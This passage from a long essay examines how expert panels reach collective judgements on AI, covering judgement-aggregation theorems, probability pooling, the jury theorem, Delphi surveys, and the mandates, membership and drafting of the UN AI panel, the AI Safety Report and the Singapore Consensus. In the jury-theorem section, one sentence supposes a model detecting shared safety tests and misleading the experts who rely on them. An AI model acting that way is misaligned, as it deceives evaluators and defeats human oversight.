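List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, and proved that replacing majority voting with another voting rule does not remove it. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate statements and the claim that both are true. Each person's judgements are complete (the person accepts or rejects every statement), consistent and deductively closed (the person accepts whatever follows from what they accept). No procedure can always turn such judgements into a group view with the same three properties if it also meets these conditions:

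- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of rational individual judgements.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's view of a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

Of the three reviewers, two accept that task-level gains are large, two accept that such gains carry over, and two accept that economy-wide gains will not be large. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group must treat statements with equal support equally, so it has to accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that economy-wide gains will be large, which implies the other two statements it has rejected.

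A group can therefore avoid the problem only by giving something up. If the reviewers voted on the premises alone and let the conclusion follow, their report would predict large economy-wide gains, which two of the three do not expect. The result also depends on which statements they treat as premises. An economist who trusts growth statistics more than studies of single tasks might prefer to start from the conclusion and reason backwards.

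If they vote only on the conclusion, the report predicts that economy-wide gains will not be large, which is what most of them believe. But they don't share a reason for it. Boris thinks gains on individual tasks will not carry over to the whole economy, and Clara thinks the gains on tasks are small to begin with. A minister who wants to raise growth would need to know which of them is right.

Deferring to a chair produces a consistent text with reasons, as long as the chair is consistent. But it gives up anonymity, because one person's judgement counts for more than the others'. If Amina is the chair, the report again predicts gains that both her colleagues doubt. List and Pettit suggest a milder version in which the chair decides only when the votes conflict, and members can appeal. The Safety Report's Chair could in principle resolve a contradiction this way.

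List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that majority voting gives consistent results if the members can be lined up so that, for every statement, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose own views are consistent. AI experts would fit this pattern if their order from most to least impressed by AI were the same on every question. Boris and Clara do not fit it, because they are sceptical about different things.

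The best way for an assessment report to avoid the theorem is probably to leave some statements out, since the theorem applies only when the group must take a view on every statement. Suppose the members vote on k linked statements, and the report includes only those accepted by more than (k − 1)/k of the members. Fewer than 1/k of the members reject any one included statement, so the members who reject at least one cannot make up the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts everything in the text, and since that member's views are consistent, so is the text.

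To guarantee that three linked statements are consistent, each must win more than two-thirds of the votes. Amina, Boris and Clara had only two votes out of three, which is exactly two-thirds. On a panel of 40, three linked statements need 27 votes each and four need 31. With 40 or more linked statements, each needs all 40 votes, so a two-thirds rule does not guarantee that a long, closely argued report will be consistent. List and Pettit doubt that many groups can accept the gaps, because a group has to decide before it can act. But an assessment panel can publish without settling every question, so gaps harm it less than they would harm a court. They mainly harm readers, who may learn least about the questions they most need answered.

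### Averaging probabilities

Many judgements about AI risk are probabilities, which a group can combine in more than one way. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 1% probability and another gives it 20%. The simple average is 10.5%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1:99 and 1:4. The combined odds are then √(1/99 × 1/4), or about 0.050, which is a probability of about 4.8%. If a precaution is worth taking at any probability above 7%, the group should take it if it uses the simple average but not if it uses the geometric mean.

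There are reasonable arguments both for averaging probabilities directly and for averaging their log odds. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the simple average when someone has no idea which of the experts to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the simple average follows from ordinary probability theory. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* points out that random errors push this average towards 50%. An expert whose considered view is 1% can easily err upwards by several points but can err downwards by only one. Averaging log odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, arguably avoids this problem.

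The methods also differ in how they handle new evidence. Suppose both experts learn of a finding that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. Their estimates rise to about 5% and 56%, which average 30%. But averaging the original estimates first and then updating gives 37%. The geometric method gives 20% in either order. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew are not convinced that this dependence on order counts against averaging. The expert who said 20% had expected such a finding more than the other expert did, so arguably deserves more weight, and updating the average gives that expert more weight.

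A reader who sees only 10.5% or 4.8% cannot tell that one expert thinks the catastrophe is 20 times as likely as the other does, or that neither believes the published number. Two experts who agreed on 10.5% would also produce an average of 10.5%. Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss treating the whole range, here 1% to 20%, as the group's opinion. This preserves the disagreement but gives less guidance, and one unusual member of a panel of 40 can widen the range considerably. Publishing all 40 estimates without names would be more informative.

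### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic mathematical argument for trusting a group in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each member of a group independently has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the correct one. The majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches 1. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 90% in a group of 41 and 98% in a group of 101.

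The jury theorem's weak point is its assumption that members judge independently, because experts who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) covers a more realistic version, in which larger groups still do better but only up to a limit set by how often the shared evidence is misleading. Suppose the evidence is sound 80% of the time and misleading 20% of the time, and each member has a 70% chance of being right when it is sound and a 30% chance when it is misleading. Each member is then right 62% of the time overall. If the members were independent, 41 of them would reach a correct majority about 94% of the time. With shared evidence, they reach one about 80% of the time, and adding thousands more members would hardly help. Experts on AI safety face this problem whenever they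 all rely on the same few tests, since a model that detects one of those tests could mislead every expert who relies on it.

Deference can do even more damage. The encyclopedia mentions a model in which members copy an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose a group has a leader and 40 other members, each of whom is right 60% of the time when judging independently, but the 40 copy the leader half the time. When the leader is right, each of the others has an 80% chance of being right, and the majority is almost certainly right. When the leader is wrong, their chance falls to 30%, and the majority is almost certainly wrong. The group is therefore right about 60% of the time, no better than the leader alone.

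When members share their sources during deliberation, each knows more, but they also become more alike, so their votes provide less independent confirmation. Complete agreement can be a warning sign. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that if some hidden influence may have captured a court's judges, a unanimous conviction can deserve less trust than one with a few dissenters. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, acquitted defendants whom all its judges had voted to convict. By the arithmetic for 40 members and 50 statements, if a panel reported full agreement on everything, it is more likely that some members deferred, tired or stayed quiet than that every member independently accepted every sentence.

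Condorcet's theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. It can justify trusting a panel's majority on whether a model can copy itself to another computer, but not on how much risk a country should accept.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to draw on a group's judgement without the social pressures of a meeting. Panellists answer a questionnaire anonymously. A facilitator sends them a summary of everyone's answers, usually an average and sometimes the reasons as well, and they answer again. After a few rounds, the facilitator takes the mean or median as the group's judgement. Panellists can change their minds without embarrassment, and they do not know which answer came from the most eminent panellist.

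The Delphi method has a fairly good record. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted 12 studies in which it did better than simply averaging separate estimates and two in which it did worse. Compared with ordinary meetings, it did better in five studies and worse in one. But seven of the 12 studies that favoured Delphi over averaging gave it only qualified support, and many Delphi experiments used students and simplified procedures.

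Panellists' answers usually move closer together over the rounds. They may be learning from each other or just drifting towards the average. Rowe and Wright tested this in an experiment where participants saw other people's reasons, only averages, or nothing between rounds. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the other two groups, but only their changes tended to improve accuracy. Convergence alone is therefore poor evidence that a panel is getting closer to the truth.

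Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, found that group size affected how likely people were to revise their forecasts, but not how much the forecasts improved. Anonymity does not remove all social pressure. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that panellists may treat a colleague's confidence as a sign of status even when it is a poor guide to expertise.

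*Delphi Critique* dismisses the method's results as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". This seems too strong given the accuracy studies, but the worry is fair for panels whose members see only averages. Rowe and Wright themselves advise against adding rounds to force a consensus when panellists have fundamental reasons for forecasting differently.

Organisers can also use Delphi to find disagreements. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports on a two-round Delphi held in mid-2024 with 29 European experts on AI governance. The organisers designed the first round to bring out the issues the experts disagreed on most, including the risks of AI and the gaps in EU rules.

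In the largest recent example on AI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025 and showed them each other's ratings and reasons. The experts rated how vulnerable different groups are on a five-point scale. They reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this gap comes from the scale. Consensus required more than 60% of the experts to choose the median rating itself, and the median can be "extremely vulnerable", the top rating, only if about half of them chose it.

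The experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes, to which they gave very different probabilities. Saeri and colleagues write that Delphi exposes such disagreements rather than resolving them. They report a mean probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities will cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval describes the uncertainty about the mean, not the range of expert opinion, and individual experts' estimates can lie far outside it.

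## How the mandate and the choice of members decide what can be disputed

A panel's chance of agreeing depends on which statements its members have to judge, and other people often decide that before the members meet. In the earlier example of 40 members with 45 easy statements and five hard ones, the chance that everyone accepts all 50 is about one in a billion. If the panel's founders declare the five hard topics out of scope, the chance of full agreement on the rest is about one in six, although no member has changed their mind. The expected number of objections falls from 20 to fewer than two.

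The choice of members, like the mandate, can affect what is disputed, since founders can pick people who are more or less likely to object. The UN panel is useful for studying both decisions because successive drafts of its mandate are public.

### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments promised a multidisciplinary panel with "balanced geographic representation" to assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, reproduces the commitment in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. The commitment does not specify how many members the panel would have or who would choose them.

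Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations and issued a first draft in March 2025. Hi-Network's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes a 20-member expert committee, which the Secretary-General would appoint, and a second body of 40. By 15 May, after five readings, the plan had changed to a single panel of 40 and a separate committee of 20 to appoint it. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, member states would nominate and elect half of the committee and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half. In early June the negotiators dropped the committee. The Secretary-General would instead recommend 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint.

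Other terms changed over the summer, as the UN General Assembly's early June draft, late June draft and final text show.

| | Early June 2025 | Late June 2025 | Final text, 26 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Maximum number of similar members | No limit | Two per nationality | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| UN employees | No rule | Not eligible | Not eligible |
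| Updates to the General Assembly | Once a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year |
| Military AI | A reminder that the Compact's commitments are non-military | Outside the resolution's scope | Outside the panel's activities |

Most of these changes made the terms stricter, but the rule on conflicts of interest may also have become narrower. The early draft covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, while the final text covers "all conflicts of interest" without mentioning potential or perceived ones.

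Governments had different reasons for accepting the result. According to the UN's account of the August meeting, Iraq, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China, warned that the group's flexibility in the negotiations did not mean it had given up on capacity-building or a real say in how the world governs AI. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence. The United States let the resolution pass without a vote, though it could have called one. It did so the same morning on an unrelated text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, which it alone opposed.

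### Forty members from 2,600 candidates

The open call for members ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations. About one applicant in 65 got a place. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates before Secretary-General Guterres chose the members, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Under the resolution, he had to weigh expertise, interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominations.

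He chose 19 women and 21 men. They come from 37 countries, according to the list in the United Nations report, and only China, Germany and the United States have the maximum of two members. China and the United States together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters but 10% of the seats. African countries have eight seats, or 20%. There is no neutral way to divide the seats. If the UN had allocated them by computing power or published research, the panel's membership would have been very different, and its members would probably have paid less attention to the languages and countries that current AI systems serve badly.

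The criteria also leave out what members think about AI. A panel could be balanced by region, sex and discipline and still consist almost entirely of people who expect rapid progress, or of people who do not.

The work is unpaid, according to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*, and most members had two or three meetings a week while preparing the first report. This probably favours people whose university or company will keep paying their salary.

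Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government. A Chinese member can therefore accept a sentence that Beijing dislikes, and two Americans can sit on a panel that Washington opposes. Ressa told the General Assembly in June 2026 that differences between nations had not been the hardest part, and that members had found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines on most issues (UN transcript, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

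Ressa had a reason to present the panel as united, but her account is plausible. The UN picked the scientists for their expertise and they speak only for themselves, so they have less to dispute than diplomats do. For the same reason, agreement between a Russian and an American scientist on this panel is little evidence that their governments agree.

### The vote on 12 February 2026

When the list of 40 names reached the General Assembly, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The UN's account of the meeting records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

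The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate. The objection was mainly to the UN having a role in AI, so a different list of experts would have done little to address it. The UN's account contains no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

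Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one person on it, the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said that this expert's close links with Russian institutions and job managing a leading state-owned bank raised serious concerns about a conflict of interest. But the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject one and accept the other 39. Any of the 117 governments that voted in favour may have had similar doubts about a candidate, which the result would not show.

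Several governments also told the new members at the meeting what they wanted from them. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran said the panel must listen to developing countries. The United Kingdom asked the members to agree among themselves how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The Assembly could have set such procedures in its own resolution.

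### Military AI

The Assembly excluded one large subject, military AI, from the panel's work. The early June draft only mentioned that the Global Digital Compact dealt with the non-military domain. Later that month, the negotiators wrote that the resolution itself did not cover the development or use of AI for military purposes. The UN General Assembly's draft of 17 July extended this limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the final text keeps that wording. Before the July change, members might have argued that they could still issue a short brief on a military topic, but they could hardly argue that now.

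The panel's July 2026 report accordingly leaves out military uses of AI and lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. It also leaves out malicious uses of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain. The resolution does not mention chemistry or biology, so the panel relied on its own interpretation for the second omission.

The panel considers chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors, and includes it among the gaps in the evidence. It can assess the risk of a terrorist group using an AI model to help make a pathogen, but not the risk of an army laboratory using the same model to make the same pathogen. Much of the evidence would be identical in the two cases, because it is about what the model can do. The report therefore does not give the total risk from AI-assisted biological weapons, and the missing part involves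 some of the users with the most money and skill.

The drafts do not explain the exclusion. A likely reason is that governments that would not let independent scientists assess their weapons could accept a panel on civilian AI. The UN handles military AI separately. In a December 2024 General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, member states raised arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation, and excluded civilian AI.

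The two resolutions fit together well on paper, but the technology is harder to divide because an army and a hospital can use the same general-purpose model. The American objection also fits badly with this division of labour, because the United States told the UN to focus on peace and security, the part of the subject this panel has to avoid.

### The narrower Safety Report

Governments nominate the Safety Report's advisers but not its writers, so they have less say over who writes it. Its scope has still narrowed. The 2026 edition deals with "emerging risks" and drops bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright.

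Some of the dropped topics were odd choices if the purpose was to make agreement easier. Researchers have measured bias in AI systems and the electricity that data centres use, whereas nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. Judging by the evidence alone, the narrower report probably contains a larger share of hard questions than the wider one did. Copyright and privacy are different, because people disagree about them largely over law, money and values. No experiment can settle how much a novelist should earn when a company trains a model on her books. Dropping these two topics may well have spared the writers some arguments, but they also expected the UN panel and others to cover what they left out.

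The UN panel took up several of the missing topics. Its report has findings on the environment and human rights, warns that current models discriminate against many individuals and communities, and describes how companion chatbots collect intimate personal data. A week after it came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the panel's report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the harms of existing systems in much less depth. They point out that this emphasis matches the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but say that unless the panel explains how it selected and ranked its topics, readers cannot tell whether a topic is prominent because it is important or because of who was on the panel.

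The complaint about emphasis seems overstated. In the executive summary, the discussion of risks starts with AI-generated child sexual abuse material, severe mental health incidents and misleading content, and only then turns to catastrophe. Bengio also gave the General Assembly a partial account of how the panel chose its topics. The members as a whole picked seven themes for their working groups, looking for those most relevant to policy:

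- the science of AI
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, autonomy and child safety
- management, capacity building and reliability

This list is broad and shows that the members chose their own agenda within the resolution's limits. It does not explain how they decided which findings deserved the most space, so the complaint about method remains unanswered.

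Narrowing a report's scope can produce real agreement on the remaining topics, but part of the dispute then moves to the choice of topics, where it is harder for readers to follow. Readers who are told that experts disagree about the pace of progress at least learn that there is a disagreement, but they can't tell from a missing chapter on copyright or autonomous weapons what the experts would have said.

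### Scientific credibility and political legitimacy

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), he argues that every body of this kind faces a dilemma because it needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy. Credibility depends on rigorous methods, independence from politics and the freedom to report evidence that governments dislike. Governments treat a panel as legitimate when they think it responds to their priorities, represents different national contexts and understands the politics of making policy. Governments can damage a panel's credibility if they are too closely involved, but they may ignore its findings if they aren't involved at all.

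The IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, deal with this by giving governments formal roles, from helping to define the questions to approving the summaries. These roles slow the process. Oweke puts an IPCC cycle at six to seven years and an IPBES assessment at three, far too long for a technology in which a two-year-old finding may be obsolete.

For the UN panel, this was a dispute between North and South. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own rules. The disagreement about government influence therefore passed from the Assembly to the panel's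 40 scientists, most of whom knew little about UN procedure.

Oweke's two goals sometimes conflict. If a government can delete an uncomfortable finding, the panel gains that government's support but loses credibility with everyone else. But much of what Oweke recommends would help with both goals: open decisions about procedure, diverse perspectives in the reports, and clear methods for selecting evidence and reviewing drafts. Tucker and colleagues, who worry more about credibility, also want the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions and handling minority positions. Britain made much the same request at the appointment meeting.

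Although the panel is formally independent, governments can still influence it through its terms of reference and its funding. The Assembly may reconsider the terms of reference in 2027, during its review of the Global Digital Compact. It told the Secretary-General to support the panel within existing resources and encouraged states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. At the June briefing, Bengio asked the delegates for money for more in-person meetings. Members are free to criticize a government's AI policy, but they may need that government's money and vote the following year.

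Staffing is similarly mixed. Oweke writes that member states did not want to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and wanted to draw on several UN agencies, which often compete for mandates and donors. The office still coordinates the secretariat, with help from other agencies. People from the United Nations University who helped with drafting answered to the panel on substance. Tucker and colleagues want a clearer separation because the office has its own policy mandate.

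### Conflicts of interest

Governments agreed much more readily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Yet by Oweke's count, four of its 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two of them, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. The Assembly barred UN employees from membership but not employees of AI companies. There is a reasonable case for including company employees, since companies build nearly all the leading models and know things about them that outsiders do not, but it depends on readers being able to see each member's interests.

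Candidates for the UN panel and its members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures. It does require donations to be public. The panel's report names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors, without giving amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but they think naming donors is not enough. For comparison, they cite the European Medicines Agency's searchable database of individual members' declarations, the World Health Organization's disclosure of members' interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC's standing committee, which reviews confidential forms. They favour public, itemised declarations for the UN panel, a standing committee, and rules on when members must withdraw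 from a discussion.

The dispute became more pointed in September 2026, when Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This would mean that its safeguards had failed only if the UN had missed the conflicts, not if it had already known about them and dealt with them. The UN's published position is that compulsory disclosure and service in a personal capacity help to keep the panel's advice impartial.

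A financial tie does not show that a finding is wrong, or even that a member argued for it. The tie would matter more if the member had drafted the passage about the company concerned, but outsiders could check that only with published declarations and a record of who worked on what. Links of this kind are common in the field. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism by Tucker and colleagues, has received a grant from the Omidyar Network, and Virginia Dignum, who co-wrote the criticism, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The article discloses both connections.

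## How expert drafts are written, reviewed and revised

An international AI report lists its contributors in its first pages, but readers will find it much harder to learn who changed a particular sentence or whose objection the writers rejected. The answer depends on the drafting process, and the Safety Report and the UN panel give the final say to different people. A third process produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities that comes out of a conference. Its second edition is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026).

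| | Safety Report, 2026 | UN panel, 2026 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | 33 writers led by a chair | 40 members in seven groups | A small writing team |
| Who comments | Outside specialists, government nominees, senior advisers, companies, civil society | The members themselves | Conference participants |
| Who decides | The writers and the Chair | A majority of the members | Presumably the writing team and a steering committee |
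| Time taken | About a year, with planning | Four months | About two months after the conference |

### The Safety Report

In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. Many people could have objected to this sentence before publication, but few of them had the power to change it.

Planning for the edition ran from February to July 2025, with two advisers helping Bengio. Besides the Chair, the writing team had two lead writers, three leads for the three main chapters, four core writers and a writing group of 24. One of these 33 people presumably wrote the first version of the sentence.

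Early drafts went to outside specialists, who are probably among the roughly 70 informal reviewers listed in the acknowledgements. Those reviewers include the economist David Autor and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. One of the specialists might have pointed out that the half-hour figure depends on how often an agent must succeed to count as reliable.

The writers then combined the chapters into a consolidated draft, which they sent to three groups:

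- the Expert Advisory Panel
- 24 senior advisers, most of them well-known academics
- representatives of 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations

At this stage, a company might have said that its newest model could do much longer tasks, and a government's nominee might have asked why the example was about programming. According to Bengio and colleagues, the writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair consider such feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate". They also decide what is appropriate, so reviewers can change the text only by persuading them.

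It is less clear what happens when the team disagrees. The writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content, but the Chair has "ultimate responsibility" for it. If most of the 33 writers wanted to keep a sentence and Bengio wanted to cut it, the first phrase suggests they would keep it, while the second suggests he would cut it. This may never have happened, but in most teams the person responsible for the text eventually gets their way.

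At least five of the civil society organisations that reviewed the draft, including SaferAI and the Carnegie Endowment, also have a staff member on the writing team, so they were partly reviewing their own colleagues' work. Their comments may still have been critical, because colleagues often disagree.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft, but the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei did not. China had a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, and two senior advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. These experts could comment on the science, but they would probably know less than the developers about how Chinese companies test and release their models. This gap matters most for the section on open-weight models, where Chinese companies are among the leaders.

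### Three editions and two updates

The writers have changed the report with each edition. The 2024 interim edition included a page of "Differing views". For the 2026 edition, the writers narrowed the scope and added scenarios and forecasts based on research by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Using outside forecasts probably makes drafting easier. The writers would struggle to agree on a probability of their own, but they can more easily agree to report the range of answers a named group of forecasters gave. The dispute is then about whether those forecasters are worth quoting.

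Timing has been a problem throughout. In a note in the 2025 edition, Bengio explained that the writers had finished on 5 December 2024 and that OpenAI had since announced much better test results for a new model, o3. The report was therefore out of date on an important point before it was published. Bengio could add a note under his own name within weeks, but sending a revised chapter back to the nominees of more than 30 governments would have taken much longer.

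In October and November 2025, the team published two short Key Updates on developments that policymakers needed to know about before the next full edition. The first covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second covered technical safeguards and risk management. Shorter, more frequent texts suit a fast-moving field, but they leave reviewers less time for each one.

### Four months at the United Nations

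The UN panel's 40 members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. The UN General Assembly had required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and allowed up to three vice-chairs. The assembly left the number of working groups to the panel, whose members chose seven. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had suggested writing four groups into the resolution: capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and sustainable development.

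Bengio explained the procedure to the General Assembly on 19 June, according to the UN transcript. Members ranked the working groups and joined the ones where they thought they could contribute most. If each member joined only one, the groups had five or six people each, including the group that wrote the first text on the whole economy. A volunteer in each group acted as facilitator, kept the group on schedule and circulated drafts, but had no additional say. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and the whole panel met weekly to discuss problems.

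The panel met in person only once, for three days in Madrid. Spain's prime minister opened the meeting on 22 April with a call for AI "governed by common rules for all", according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026). His government was also paying for some of the panel's work, but there is no sign that this political request changed the report.

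In Madrid the members discussed the report's structure and scope and set up an editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. The group met weekly, was open to any member, and handled "time-sensitive editorial decisions". It may have had more influence than that description suggests, because publication was about ten weeks away and nearly every editorial decision was time-sensitive. Members with less free time had to rely on those who attended.

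The members also considered what to do if one of them disagreed with a statement strongly enough to hold up the whole report. They agreed on a final sign-off, in which each member had time to read the full text and then gave a "go" or "no-go". A member who disagreed could not block publication, but the panel would state the disagreement at the end of the report. Bengio told the Assembly that nobody had used this option.

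This rule is sensible but blunt. Suppose an economist on the panel accepts everything except one sentence on jobs. As Bengio described the rule, the economist must either sign off on the text or appear at the end of it as an objector, perhaps the only one of 40. Most people would let the sentence go. The lack of formal dissent is therefore weak evidence that everyone accepted each sentence. It is better evidence that nobody found the whole report unacceptable, since anyone who did could have objected without blocking it.

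The rule also leaves the required majority undefined. Bengio said that members sometimes kept to points that a "sufficient majority" agreed on, and that no one could veto what the majority thought. On a panel of 40, a majority could be anywhere from 21 to 39 members. The United Nations report's account of the process mentions the Madrid meeting and over 60 virtual meetings but not the sign-off. Governments learned how the panel handles dissent mainly because the European Union asked about it at the June briefing.

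### Who helped and who reviewed

Three people from the United Nations University helped the panel with editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs came from five other UN bodies, including UNESCO and the UN human rights office. Rapporteurs usually keep the record of a meeting, which can affect what participants later believe they agreed on. The United Nations says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

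Outside review was the weakest part of the process. The General Assembly allows the panel to consult external experts informally, and IE University reports that some members took part in a symposium with academics while preparing the report. The symposium discussed public trust and regulation, which is very different from having a specialist check a draft line by line. On 19 June, Bengio still described a mechanism for consulting people outside the panel as something the members might set up. The report describes itself as a foundation for wider consultation.

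Governments had even less chance to comment. When India asked the panel at the June briefing to give opportunities as much attention as risks, the members had already signed off. The Secretary-General told reporters on 1 July that the assessment was going to every government that morning, according to the United Nations transcript. The public could read it the same day. By contrast, governments' nominees comment on the Safety Report while the writers can still change it.

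The reference list shows some signs of haste. It includes the 2026 Safety Report twice, a study of flattering chatbots in two consecutive entries, and one OECD report on schools three times. The working groups probably compiled separate lists that nobody had time to merge properly. These mistakes are harmless, but with enough time to catch them, outside reviewers could also have looked for more serious ones.

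People have drawn opposite conclusions from the speed of the work. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praises the experts for reaching a high degree of scientific consensus very quickly. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel smoothed over the disagreements it was supposed to document. Quick agreement can mean that the evidence was clear or that objectors ran out of time. Ressa's account suggests some of both. She found agreement across national lines easy, but she told the Assembly of moments of "hair-tearing frustration" and said that consensus has a downside, because a group of 40 builds "toward the center".

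She concluded that governments were receiving "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This is probably true for the more worried members, who would have written a more alarming report on their own. But if the text is a compromise, it cannot be true for everyone, because a member who thinks the panel exaggerates the danger of losing control of AI would have written a calmer report.

### The Singapore Consensus

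Singapore held its first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in April 2025 and the second on 18 and 19 May 2026. Before the first meeting, the organisers wrote a consultation draft that drew on the Safety Report and other lists of research priorities. Participants commented on it in writing and in person, and the organisers revised it over several rounds. They aimed to collect points of broad agreement, so they had a reason to leave out proposals that participants disagreed about.

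The 2026 edition updates that text. Its steering committee has 14 members, including Bengio, and it has three lead writers and four other writing coordinators. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They include staff from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei as well as from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which fills the gap in the Safety Report's industry review. All of them contributed as individuals, so their employers are not committed to anything in the document.

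Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority was more closely involved than any government agency was in the other two processes. It held a seat on the steering committee and provided two of the writing coordinators and several members of the secretariat. This probably matters less for a list of research topics than it would for an assessment of Singapore's own policies.

Casper and Mindermann describe the document as "a scientific consensus on technical AI safety research priorities, not a policy document", and mention a "high level of expert agreement". This seems close to broad consensus, but readers cannot tell from it how many of the contributors would put a particular topic on their own list, or whether those who commented most were typical of the rest.

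### Agreeing on questions and agreeing on findings

The Singapore process looks easier than the other two because its main product is a list of questions. Two researchers can agree that someone should measure a danger even if only one of them expects to find it. In a large group, even a small difference in how readily each person agrees matters. If each of 100 people independently has a 99% chance of accepting a finding and a 99.9% chance of accepting a research question, the chance that all of them accept is 37% for the finding and 90% for the question.

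Another reason, according to Casper and Mindermann, is that companies and countries competing to build capable AI often have a common interest in managing its risks, and they lose little by sharing safety research outside areas of sensitive intellectual property. For example, Meta and Alibaba have both published the weights of powerful models, while other contributors worry about the misuse of such models. Both sides can support research on safeguards that survive tampering without conceding anything about whether companies should publish the weights.

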